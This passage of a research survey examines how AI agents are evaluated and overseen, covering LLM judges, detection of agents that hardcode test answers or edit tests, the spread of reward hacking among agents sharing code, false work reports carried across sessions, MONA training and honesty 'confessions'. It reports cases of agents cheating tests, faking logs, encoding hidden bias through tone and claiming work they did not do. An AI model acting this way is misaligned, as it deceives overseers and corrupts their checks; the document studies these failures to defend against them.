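No such formula exists for a real website, but a judge that knew more about real visitors might predict their behaviour better. That knowledge was of limited use here, because Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors would respond. If they had made social proof attractive to those visitors, the judge would probably have made fewer mistakes. They accept that the size of the gap depends on these choices, but defend its direction by citing published experiments on real websites, in which roughly two thirds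 of the ideas that experts found plausible did nothing or did harm. This makes it likely that a judge would also struggle with a real signup page, but not that it would make mistakes as often as it did in the simulation.

### The missing email check

The third rejection counted as a judge error may have been right. The agent had removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and signups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified signups, and someone who wants customers they can email might well agree.

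Suppose 97 people complete signup with the check, all with working addresses. Without it, 104 sign up, but 12 of their addresses are false or mistyped. Removing the check therefore adds 7 signups but leaves the company able to reach 5 fewer people. An outcome-reading evaluator that counts signups would accept the change, because signups are themselves a proxy for customers. The run that peaked at 104 also reached that peak by removing a verification step.

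A judge can therefore help even when a good measurement is available, because it can consider why the company wanted signups. The experiment had no evaluator that combined the judge with the measurement, such as one that required signups to rise and let the judge veto a change.

### An outcome in every cycle

Reading the outcome worked so well because the simulator delivered it immediately and without noise. Suppose a real page gets about 100 signups a day, with ordinary random variation. If a change adds 7 signups a day, the next day's count will still be lower than the previous day's about three times in ten, and if a change removes 6, the count will be higher about a third of the time. An outcome-reading evaluator that compared single days would make mistakes almost as often as the judge did. Comparing the sixteen days before the change with the sixteen days after it would reduce the chance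 of mistaking the 7-signup gain for a loss to about 3%, but each cycle would take more than two weeks.

For the subscription company, six cycles would take three years, unless its evaluator relied on a surrogate such as logins.

Even when the measurement is perfect, an evaluator that accepts only improvements rejects some useful changes. Park and Choi note that it rejects useful maintenance, because signups stay the same, and any change that makes things worse at first but prepares for a larger gain.

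### Same judge, different evidence

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares access with ability more directly by varying both. It uses three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

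On one set of claims checked against source documents, showing a judge the documents helped much more than using a better judge. The best judge without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing scores 0.5, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775. On one measure, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text.

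Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers in response to a judge, much as an agent does in a loop. The first answers met 84% of the task's constraints, such as a required format. After feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met only 70%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints, a more realistic case, did nearly as much damage. When the system was told to revise without feedback, the answers met 87%, and with an accurate list of the failures they met 90%. The researchers had recorded many numerical predictions from their theory beforehand, and most of them failed, so these measurements are more convincing than the theory.

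Access to more evidence isn't enough on its own, though. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers judges that can open files, query databases or repeat a crucial step before they decide. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that only read the record of a run, on 155 tasks involving web searches, databases and office software. It measured F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a judge finds every success and never mistakes a failure for one. Being able to look things up raised the average F1 by 0.13, but only to 0.72. Advani's judges gained nothing from seeing the actions that a correct solution required.

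A judge can also miss most of the possible gain from choosing among several attempts. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports on a coding agent that solved 75.5% of 500 software problems on its first attempt. With three attempts at each problem and a perfect choice among them, it would have solved 82.2%. With a language model choosing, it solved 75.9%, at three and a half times the cost.

### Cheating that shows in the code

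The best evidence for judges comes from tasks where the judge can see the fault directly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, together with some of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. A judge then read the problem and the finished program and decided whether the agent had cheated.

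On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes judging two of the agents, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Tests hidden from the agents added little. A few legitimate programs failed one of them, and three flawed shortcuts passed them all.

The low number of false alarms is well supported, but the low number of missed cheats isn't. The paper reports 12 cases of reward hacking in 308 submissions, only four of them on the clear problems. People also reviewed mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would probably have been counted as honest.

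On the other nine problems, the tests contained errors or accepted only one of several correct answers. GPT-5 missed two cheats on these problems, both on a problem with a wrong test that the agents had apparently written their programs to pass. The judge hadn't seen the tests, so the programs may have looked like honest mistakes. In this case, showing the tests to the judge might have helped more than replacing the judge.

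Detecting a cheat also doesn't show whether the program works, just as catching exploits didn't correct the failures that involved no exploit in Kezendirane's office task. On the clear problems, 21% of the programs from OpenAI's Codex and 35% of those from Claude Code contained no cheat but were still wrong. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger software with more complicated goals.

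### Learning a rubric from known results

If a company already knows how some runs turned out, it can use them to improve its judge's instructions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called RubricForge. A model judges runs with known results, examines the ones it got wrong and rewrites its rubric to avoid those mistakes. After several rounds, the method keeps the version of the rubric whose judgments agree best with the results of a separate set of runs.

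The researchers tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on customer-service tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. Of 52 failed runs, the judge passed nine with a general rubric and six with the learned one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as "about half as often".

In one of the three runs that made the difference, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The error message was in the transcript, and the learned rubric directed the judge to this kind of evidence. Better judging should help in this way when the transcript already contains the evidence.

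The result is weak, however. A difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.248). With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs, and six of the eight runs it passed with the learned rubric were failures. The judge was right 77% of the time with the learned rubric, while rejecting every run would have been right 84% of the time.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) got better results without using known outcomes. A model explored the software, then wrote a rubric for the particular repair. Using the rubric to choose among 16 attempted repairs yielded a working one 40.6% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best method that scored repairs without exploring the software.

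### Four ways to check a coding agent

Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, tried four kinds of verifier for training coding agents: tests, judges that look at web pages, users, and an agent that inspects whole programs. The team used each on a different kind of task, so the results don't show which verifier is best. For a similar reason, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoids putting evaluators with different information on one leaderboard.

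An agent could pass the tests by finding the published solution online instead of fixing the software. The team added a monitor that read the agent's commands and web requests and reduced the reward for such shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The monitor had information about how the agent reached its solution, which the tests lacked. But these figures also depend on the monitor, so a pass that used a shortcut it didn't detect would count as clean.

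For web pages, the team compared static judges, which saw only code or screenshots, with an interactive judge, which scored recordings of a program clicking through the page in a browser. Agents trained against the static judges raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, the code stayed about the same length and the pages scored better on tests.

The static judges ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models and still be a poor choice for deciding whether to accept a particular page.

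The team regards users as the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. It collected about 125,000 conversations between its company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and used a model to label the engineers' replies as approving, neutral or critical. A model trained on these labels solved 59.8% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on examples. But a user who accepts the work and moves on to the next request can count as approving, even if the agent's report was false and the user believed it.

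For whole programs, the verifier was an agent that turned the specification into a checklist, then inspected and ran the code. The team gave it up to four versions of each program and measured how often it chose the one that did best on the original project's tests. Better instructions raised this rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6%. With the best instructions, the rate ranged from 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some verifiers read the code without running it, repaired the program before scoring it, or made excuses for failed tests. The verifiers had access to everything they needed, so in this case the limit was the quality of their judgment.

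### How much a stronger judge can add

Suppose 100 people have their agents cancel a gym membership, and every agent receives the same thank-you page. The gym has actually ended 80 of the memberships. A judge that sees only the page has the same evidence in all 100 cases, so it can do no better than accept them all and be right 80 times. In general, the highest accuracy that any judge can reach is

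$$A_{\max} = \sum_e \max_y P(e, y)$$

where $e$ is the evidence the judge sees, $y$ is the true outcome, and $P(e, y)$ is the probability that the two occur together. For each piece of evidence, the best a judge can do is to name the most likely outcome. A stronger judge may get closer to this limit, but only different evidence can raise it. A phone call to the gym would raise it to 100%.

To reach the limit, a judge also has to know which outcome is most likely. This was easy in the contest problems, since anyone who can program knows that a list of copied answers isn't a solution. It was hard on the signup page, even though the files completely determined the number of signups and a perfect judge could have been right every time. The simulator's formula wasn't in the files or in general knowledge about websites, so the judge could have learned it only from someone who knew it or from enough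 past results.

A company can find out which problem it has by judging a set of runs with known outcomes under different conditions. If a stronger model does much better on the same evidence, the original model was too weak. If the original model does much better with an extra file or a database query, it lacked access to evidence it needed. If neither change helps, the judge may lack the past results it needs to learn what the evidence means.

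A stronger judge could help the subscription company's manager check the agent's summary against the logs. But it could not reliably predict how many customers will leave, because the company has almost no past results showing how messages like these affect that number.

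## What happens when later work relies on the agent's own reports?

Suppose the subscription company runs its agent every week. In the first week's summary, the agent reports that the campaign has secured two hundred customers, which nobody can confirm yet. The agent starts the next session with no memory of the first, so it reads the summary to learn the campaign's status. It treats those customers as secured and sends its next offer to other people. By the fourth week, the budget and the list of customers to leave alone depend on a number the agent guessed in the first week.

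Later work often starts from a report on earlier work. In the signup-page experiment, anyone relying on the agent's own reports to continue the work would have started with 54 claims of improvement, 30 of them wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that a false claim that gets through review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the steps.

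*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) follows one error of this kind across three apps. An agent was listing subscriptions to cancel. The bank's bill-payment page showed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. It later wrote down four subscriptions with prices, including Netflix and a gym, and saved the list as a document. It then copied the list into a post and added that it had checked another website, which it hadn't opened. By then the original mistake was 50 steps back, and the agent, which could see only its last 20 screenshots, was using the saved document as its source instead of the bank page.

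### Five handovers

Suppose a project goes through five handovers, and each independently carries a 10% chance that a false claim gets in undetected. The chance that none does is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so about two in five such projects end up relying on at least one false claim, even though nine handovers in ten are sound.

The 10% is only an illustration. In a sample of 435 real coding reports, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. At that rate, if nobody noticed these claims, only about one project in ten would get through five handovers without one. But reviewers catch some false claims, and others don't affect later work.

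Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, since it makes the fifth handover no riskier than the first. As a project grows, the agent has more to get wrong and each claim becomes harder to check. If the risk rose in equal steps from 10% at the first handover to 30% at the fifth, only 32% of projects would get through all five without an error.

A false claim can also make the next one more likely, because the next agent reasons from it. This wouldn't change the 59%, which depends only on the risk while the record is still clean, but it would give the remaining projects more false claims. If the risk at each handover rises to 40% once the record contains a false claim, the affected projects end up with 1.9 false claims on average, compared with 1.2 if the risk stays constant.

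Dependence can also increase the share of projects with no false claims. If half of all projects have a 20% risk at each handover and the other half have none, the average risk is still 10%, but 66% of projects have no false claims. The coding reports show some clustering of this kind. The 435 reports contained at least 319 unfaithful claims. If these had been distributed at random, at most 48% of the reports would have had none, but 63% had none and 57 reports had three or more. This may be partly because longer reports contain more claims.

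### Why the next reader may not notice

An agent that receives only a summary can miss details that might have made it suspicious. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this on an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, using a forged record that contained a false claim. When the orchestrator read the record itself, it noticed in all 180 trials that the record didn't show where it came from, and it adopted the false claim once. In another 180 trials, a weaker agent read the record and sent the orchestrator a summary. Only 96 of the summaries mentioned the missing origin, and the orchestrator adopted the claim 75 times.

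Keeping the warning in the summary helped, but the orchestrator still adopted the claim in 21 of the 96 trials with the warning, compared with 54 of the 84 without it. The orchestrator also did less work of its own when it delegated the reading, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the summary.

A summary can mislead without containing anything false. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) notes that a summary may keep a conclusion but drop a condition it depends on. For example, the company's agent may find that discounts help with customers who have complained about the price. If the next summary shortens this to "discounts help", a later session may send discounts to everyone.

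An agent doesn't always correct its notes when it sees new evidence. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly recorded its location and listed a metal pot as full of an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room in its memory but kept the false claim about the pot through several more updates, although the pot was empty every time. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent had noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted the note, the agent built taller towers.

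*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their first error and found a median of five recorded hops between the error and its first symptom. Typically an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone then acted on it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time. Adding a reviewer may not help much if the reviewer starts from the agent's write-up, since Greenblatt has described cases where a write-up persuaded reviewers.

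### Longer tasks and larger gaps

In software projects, the report passed on to later work is often a test score. *SpecBench* measured how misleading that score becomes as projects grow. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine those features without adding new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both.

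Agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests at every task size, but the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew with the task. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The trend is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short tasks are hard and some long ones divide easily into parts.

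Kezendirane pointed out that most of this gap comes from features that don't work together, and little of it is deliberate. For example, on a database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. Each part passed its own tests, but a query that needed all of them failed because the parts couldn't share information. The visible score was 100% and the hidden score was 35%. The agent hadn't cheated, but a developer who took over the project with only the visible score would have been badly misled.

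In one clearly deliberate exploit, an agent that had to build a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table over the real compiler, so anyone continuing from there would have started with code that couldn't compile new programs.

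Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it on the compiler task by 25 points.

Checks can hold up much better when their designers expect cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times, and a language-model judge audited all 1,300 attempts. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the checker or opening a solution file. In 10.2% (132 attempts), it submitted work that clearly bypassed the check, but none of these submissions earned any reward.

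Before the runs, the researchers had another agent try to cheat on each task, and revised the tasks where it succeeded. During the runs, they blocked some routes to outside help and kept the final tests hidden. On some tasks, an agent also clicked through the finished application to check whether it worked.

The perfect record covers only the exploits the audit identified. Desai and colleagues point out that they would have missed any exploit that left no trace and set off no alarm, so their rates are lower bounds. Every task also had a human-written reference solution to check the work against.

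### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that share their work can pass on bad methods as well as false facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this, most with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

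Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. A shared file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% exaggerates the effect of seeing the cheat. Team members were also told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the file was empty and they were not told this. A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because Vaid planted the cheats and changed only their number.

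| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid's results suggest that an accepted cheat encourages the next agent to cheat both by seeming to give permission and by showing it how to pass. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

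To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

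Cheating carried over to new problems most strongly within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The danger therefore seems greatest when agents work on the same problem and can copy each other's code.

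### When the product is itself a report

Automated research is the hardest case, because its product is a paper and the truth or importance of a finding may stay unsettled for years. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the true quality of research as something nobody can compute, which leaves only proxies. Later systems then read these papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that the scientific literature already leaves out many negative results, and that retracted papers often still receive favourable citations. A research agent that searches this literature for ideas starts with those errors and may add errors of its own.

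A paper can mislead by reporting only selected results, even if every number in it is correct. Machine-learning researchers normally choose a method using one set of data and measure its accuracy once on another, the test set. Suppose a system instead tries 20 methods on 1,000 test examples, and every method is really 70% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about 73%. A paper that reports only that method overstates its accuracy by about three points.

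Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research systems for this fault. They asked each system to choose from sets of five candidate projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, and asked each system to choose again. In 200 trials per condition, The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

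The same study found papers that misdescribed their data. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. The system had sometimes used only part of the data or invented its own, and some of the papers didn't mention this. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, and attribute the substitutions to a preference for whatever was quick and scored well.

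They also asked a language model to audit research projects, half of which contained a serious fault. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. It caught 67% of the projects with selective reporting, up from 32% with the paper alone. Both research systems used models that are now old, and the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, so these figures may not apply to current systems. Even so, it makes sense that the auditor struggled with the paper alone, because a paper doesn't show the experiments its author left out.

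Many developers don't release what such an auditor needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems. Of these, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Only 38% described any method for checking whether a finding was new. Nine systems used their own results to decide what to do next, and only one of these, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside that loop.

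Some fields have better checks. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem matters. Laboratory robots can test a claim against a physical measurement, but the measurement still needs interpreting. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, which reported making dozens of new materials before other scientists questioned how it had identified them.

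### Records that a later agent can't rewrite

An *append-only* record lets an agent add entries but not change old ones. A later session can't change "probably" to "certainly" without leaving a trace, and the record shows who made each claim and when. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of keeping an agent's lessons from earlier tasks. Accuracy was 43.2% when a model kept rewriting its notes, 50.0% when it could only add to them, and 76.6% when the agent had the raw records of earlier runs. Most of the loss therefore came from condensing the records into notes, and an append-only rule recovered only a small part of it.

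Such a record can establish what an agent claimed at the time, whether or not the claim was true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends storing results with their evidence and listing unfinished checks separately. The subscription company's record could then give the number of messages sent, link to the email log, and mark the number of retained customers as unknown. If someone later finds a mistake, they need to correct the shared record. If they correct only one session's decision, the next session will still read the false entry.

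### Logs written by the host system

The *host system*, the software that runs the agent, can keep its own log of every command, file change and reply. If the agent can't edit this log, someone can compare it with the agent's report and catch any claim to have run tests that never ran. Keeping the agent from editing the log matters, since GPT-OSS-120B put false data into a log that it was supposed to write itself.

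A host log can show what action the agent took and what response it received, but not whether the company's emails kept any customers or whether the gym ended the membership.

A reliable record also does not protect a reader who trusts another source. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) gave simulated actors false testimony while an independent authority decided what entered the official history of their world. The false testimony never entered that history, but actors configured to trust its source believed it and acted on it.

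### Doing the work again

The remaining option is to repeat a check instead of relying on the agent's report of it. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a report of completion only after reading back the state of the environment. The system reclassifies the completion as false if later observations contradict it, because a successful check shows only what was true when it ran.

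How much a repeated check establishes depends on what it repeats. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for ten software fixes that an agent had announced to other agents, and four failed the check. In all four cases, the authors found matching code somewhere on the system, so the check mainly caught wrong or ambiguous directions for finding the code. The check searched the files without running the program, so even the six fixes that passed might not work. The study covered only ten claims, all checked by the people who run the system, so it is weak evidence about other agents.

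Repeating an experiment has a similar limit. If someone reruns the luckiest of the 20 methods with the same code, data and random seed, it will score 73% again. This confirms that the paper reported the number correctly, but it doesn't remove the inflation from choosing the luckiest method. The same method would score about 70% on new data.

The subscription company can rerun the query behind its at-risk count in seconds, and should do so before each new session uses the old figure. Repeating the campaign would take another six months.

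## Does rewarding the process or honest reporting solve the problem?

Rewarding the process or honest reporting solves only part of the problem. Better judges, surrogates and repeated checks are all meant to estimate the outcome more closely. A developer can instead change what earns the reward, so that an agent gains less by looking successful. The developer can reward each step for being a good idea, reward a separate account of the work for being honest, or penalise inflated reports found in random audits. All three can work without a score for the final outcome, but none of them measures how many customers the subscription company kept.

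### Approving a step before its results arrive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, if an early action leads to a high score later, training makes that action more likely, even if an overseer disliked it at the time.

Suppose the subscription company's agent can either reply to quiet complaints or close them without replying. An overseer gives 2 points for replying and 1 for closing. At the end of the night, the dashboard adds 2 points if the agent replied and 5 if it closed them. Ordinary training compares the totals, which are 4 for replying and 6 for closing, so it favors closing. The overseer scored the step correctly, but the later reward outweighed that score.

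Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step separately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, an overseer predicts how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This prediction is the approval, $r^A$. Training adds any immediate reward, $r^I$, and ignores everything the agent earns later:

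$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

In practice, software cuts each run into single steps and trains the agent on each one as if it were a complete run. The agent learns to reply to the complaints, because replying scores 2 and closing them scores 1. It can still learn long plans, because the overseer considers later effects when approving a step, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to help.

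### A loan officer that hid nationality

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash with invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers designed the data so that an agent would earn more reward by using nationality. The rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent gained 1 point for the rewarded decision and lost 1 point for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

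Under ordinary training, the average rose well above 0.4, although the summaries rarely triggered the penalty. The model had learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the agent's score fell sharply.

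With the same rewards, MONA reached about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. MONA did not use the reward for the decision to train the step that wrote the summary, so training did not encourage the model to slant the summary.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

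In another experiment, the model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. When the task was to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

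### The overseer has to see the point

Approval must rest on a prediction of an action's effects rather than a measurement of them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the slanted summaries came back. The subscription company would make the same mistake if it approved of closing complaints because the at-risk count fell afterward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer feedback given before the outcome is known to feedback given afterward. They leave flattery within a single message to other methods.

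This restriction makes it hard for an agent to learn good plans that people don't understand, as well as bad ones. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

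Approval is also a proxy. An agent can no longer gain by setting up a trick that earns reward later, but it can gain by making a bad step sound good. Letting it explain its proposals helps the overseer but also gives the agent more room to persuade. The size of the steps matters too. If the company's manager approves the whole night's work at seven in the morning, the night counts as a single step, and the agent has as much reason as before to polish the summary.

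Having an overseer rate every step of every run would be expensive, so developers would probably train a model to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of runs. MONA with ideal approval produced none, and the agent did the job properly in 99.9% of runs. With the best learned approver, Heath also saw no cheating, but the agent did the job in only 11.9% of runs. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent with so little skill has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could improve the agent's work or lead it to cheat.

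For the subscription company, step approval would stop the agent from closing the quiet complaints, since any sensible overseer can tell that closing them doesn't retain subscribers. But the overseer doesn't know whether sending 3,000 discount emails is a good idea, and one who wrongly believes that discounts work will train the agent to send the emails.

### A second score, for honesty alone

Ordinary scoring can penalize honest reporting. Smyth and colleagues point out that if an agent admits it read only half the files, its report may get a lower rating than one that claims a complete review. Training then discourages the agent from admitting that its work is incomplete.

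OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this conflict. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, a system message asked it for a "confession" that listed the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assessed whether it met each one, and noted any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore kept any reward from cheating and could earn more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

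On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of responses. Because that is a share of all responses, the share of failures it did not confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in 50% of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model admitted at least half of its failures in 11 of 12 evaluations. In five tests for hallucination (making up facts), it hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of responses, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. That means it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of responses, it confessed to hallucinations that hadn't happened, so more than a fifth of these confessions were false.

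Confessions show the developer where to look for misbehaviour, but they don't discourage it, because the model keeps its reward after confessing. They work only while nobody rewards the agent for listing few faults. If a company makes five attempts at a task and keeps the one whose confession lists the fewest faults, it will favour attempts in which the agent hid its faults well. The same happens in a loop that sends the agent back to work until it has nothing left to confess.

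### How can a judge grade honesty without the outcome?

OpenAI trained the confessions without labels showing whether the model had followed its instructions. The judge only had to decide whether each confession was accurate and supported by evidence. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually be the easiest way to satisfy such a judge.

Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the cheat. Now suppose the model has cheated and is asked whether it did, and that a denial would also fool the grader half the time. A model that knows how it cheated can confess and point to the line of code, and the grader will probably accept that more than half the time. Confessing then scores higher than denying, even though the same grader was easy to fool about the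 task.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its length, and the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

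The argument is weaker for subtle faults. A judge can easily confirm an admission that points to the fault, but it must search the whole run to confirm a denial. If the judge overlooks the fault 95% of the time, but understands and accepts a correct admission only 90% of the time, denying the fault scores higher. A judge is likely to overlook faults in work that is hard to score.

A developer could pay more for admissions, but only up to a point. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward $r$ if it came with an input that made the program fail, which software could check. The answer "correct" always earned $b$, because the reward didn't check it. If the model finds a working input in a share $p$ of its attempts, honesty should survive roughly when

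$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, so its reward for a proven bug had to be about 1.36 times its reward for an unchecked "correct" to reach the threshold. No run above the threshold ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct. When $pr/b$ reached 3, however, the excessive reward for proven bugs taught two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

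Scoring the report separately could also catch this opposite fault. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes giving an evaluator the same piece of work with an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much. The evaluator should give all three the same credit for the work but different scores for reporting. In one real case of overstatement, an agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places in a program, but in one of them it had only imported the label's code. Nobody has yet tested whether feedback from such scores makes agents more honest without slowing their work.

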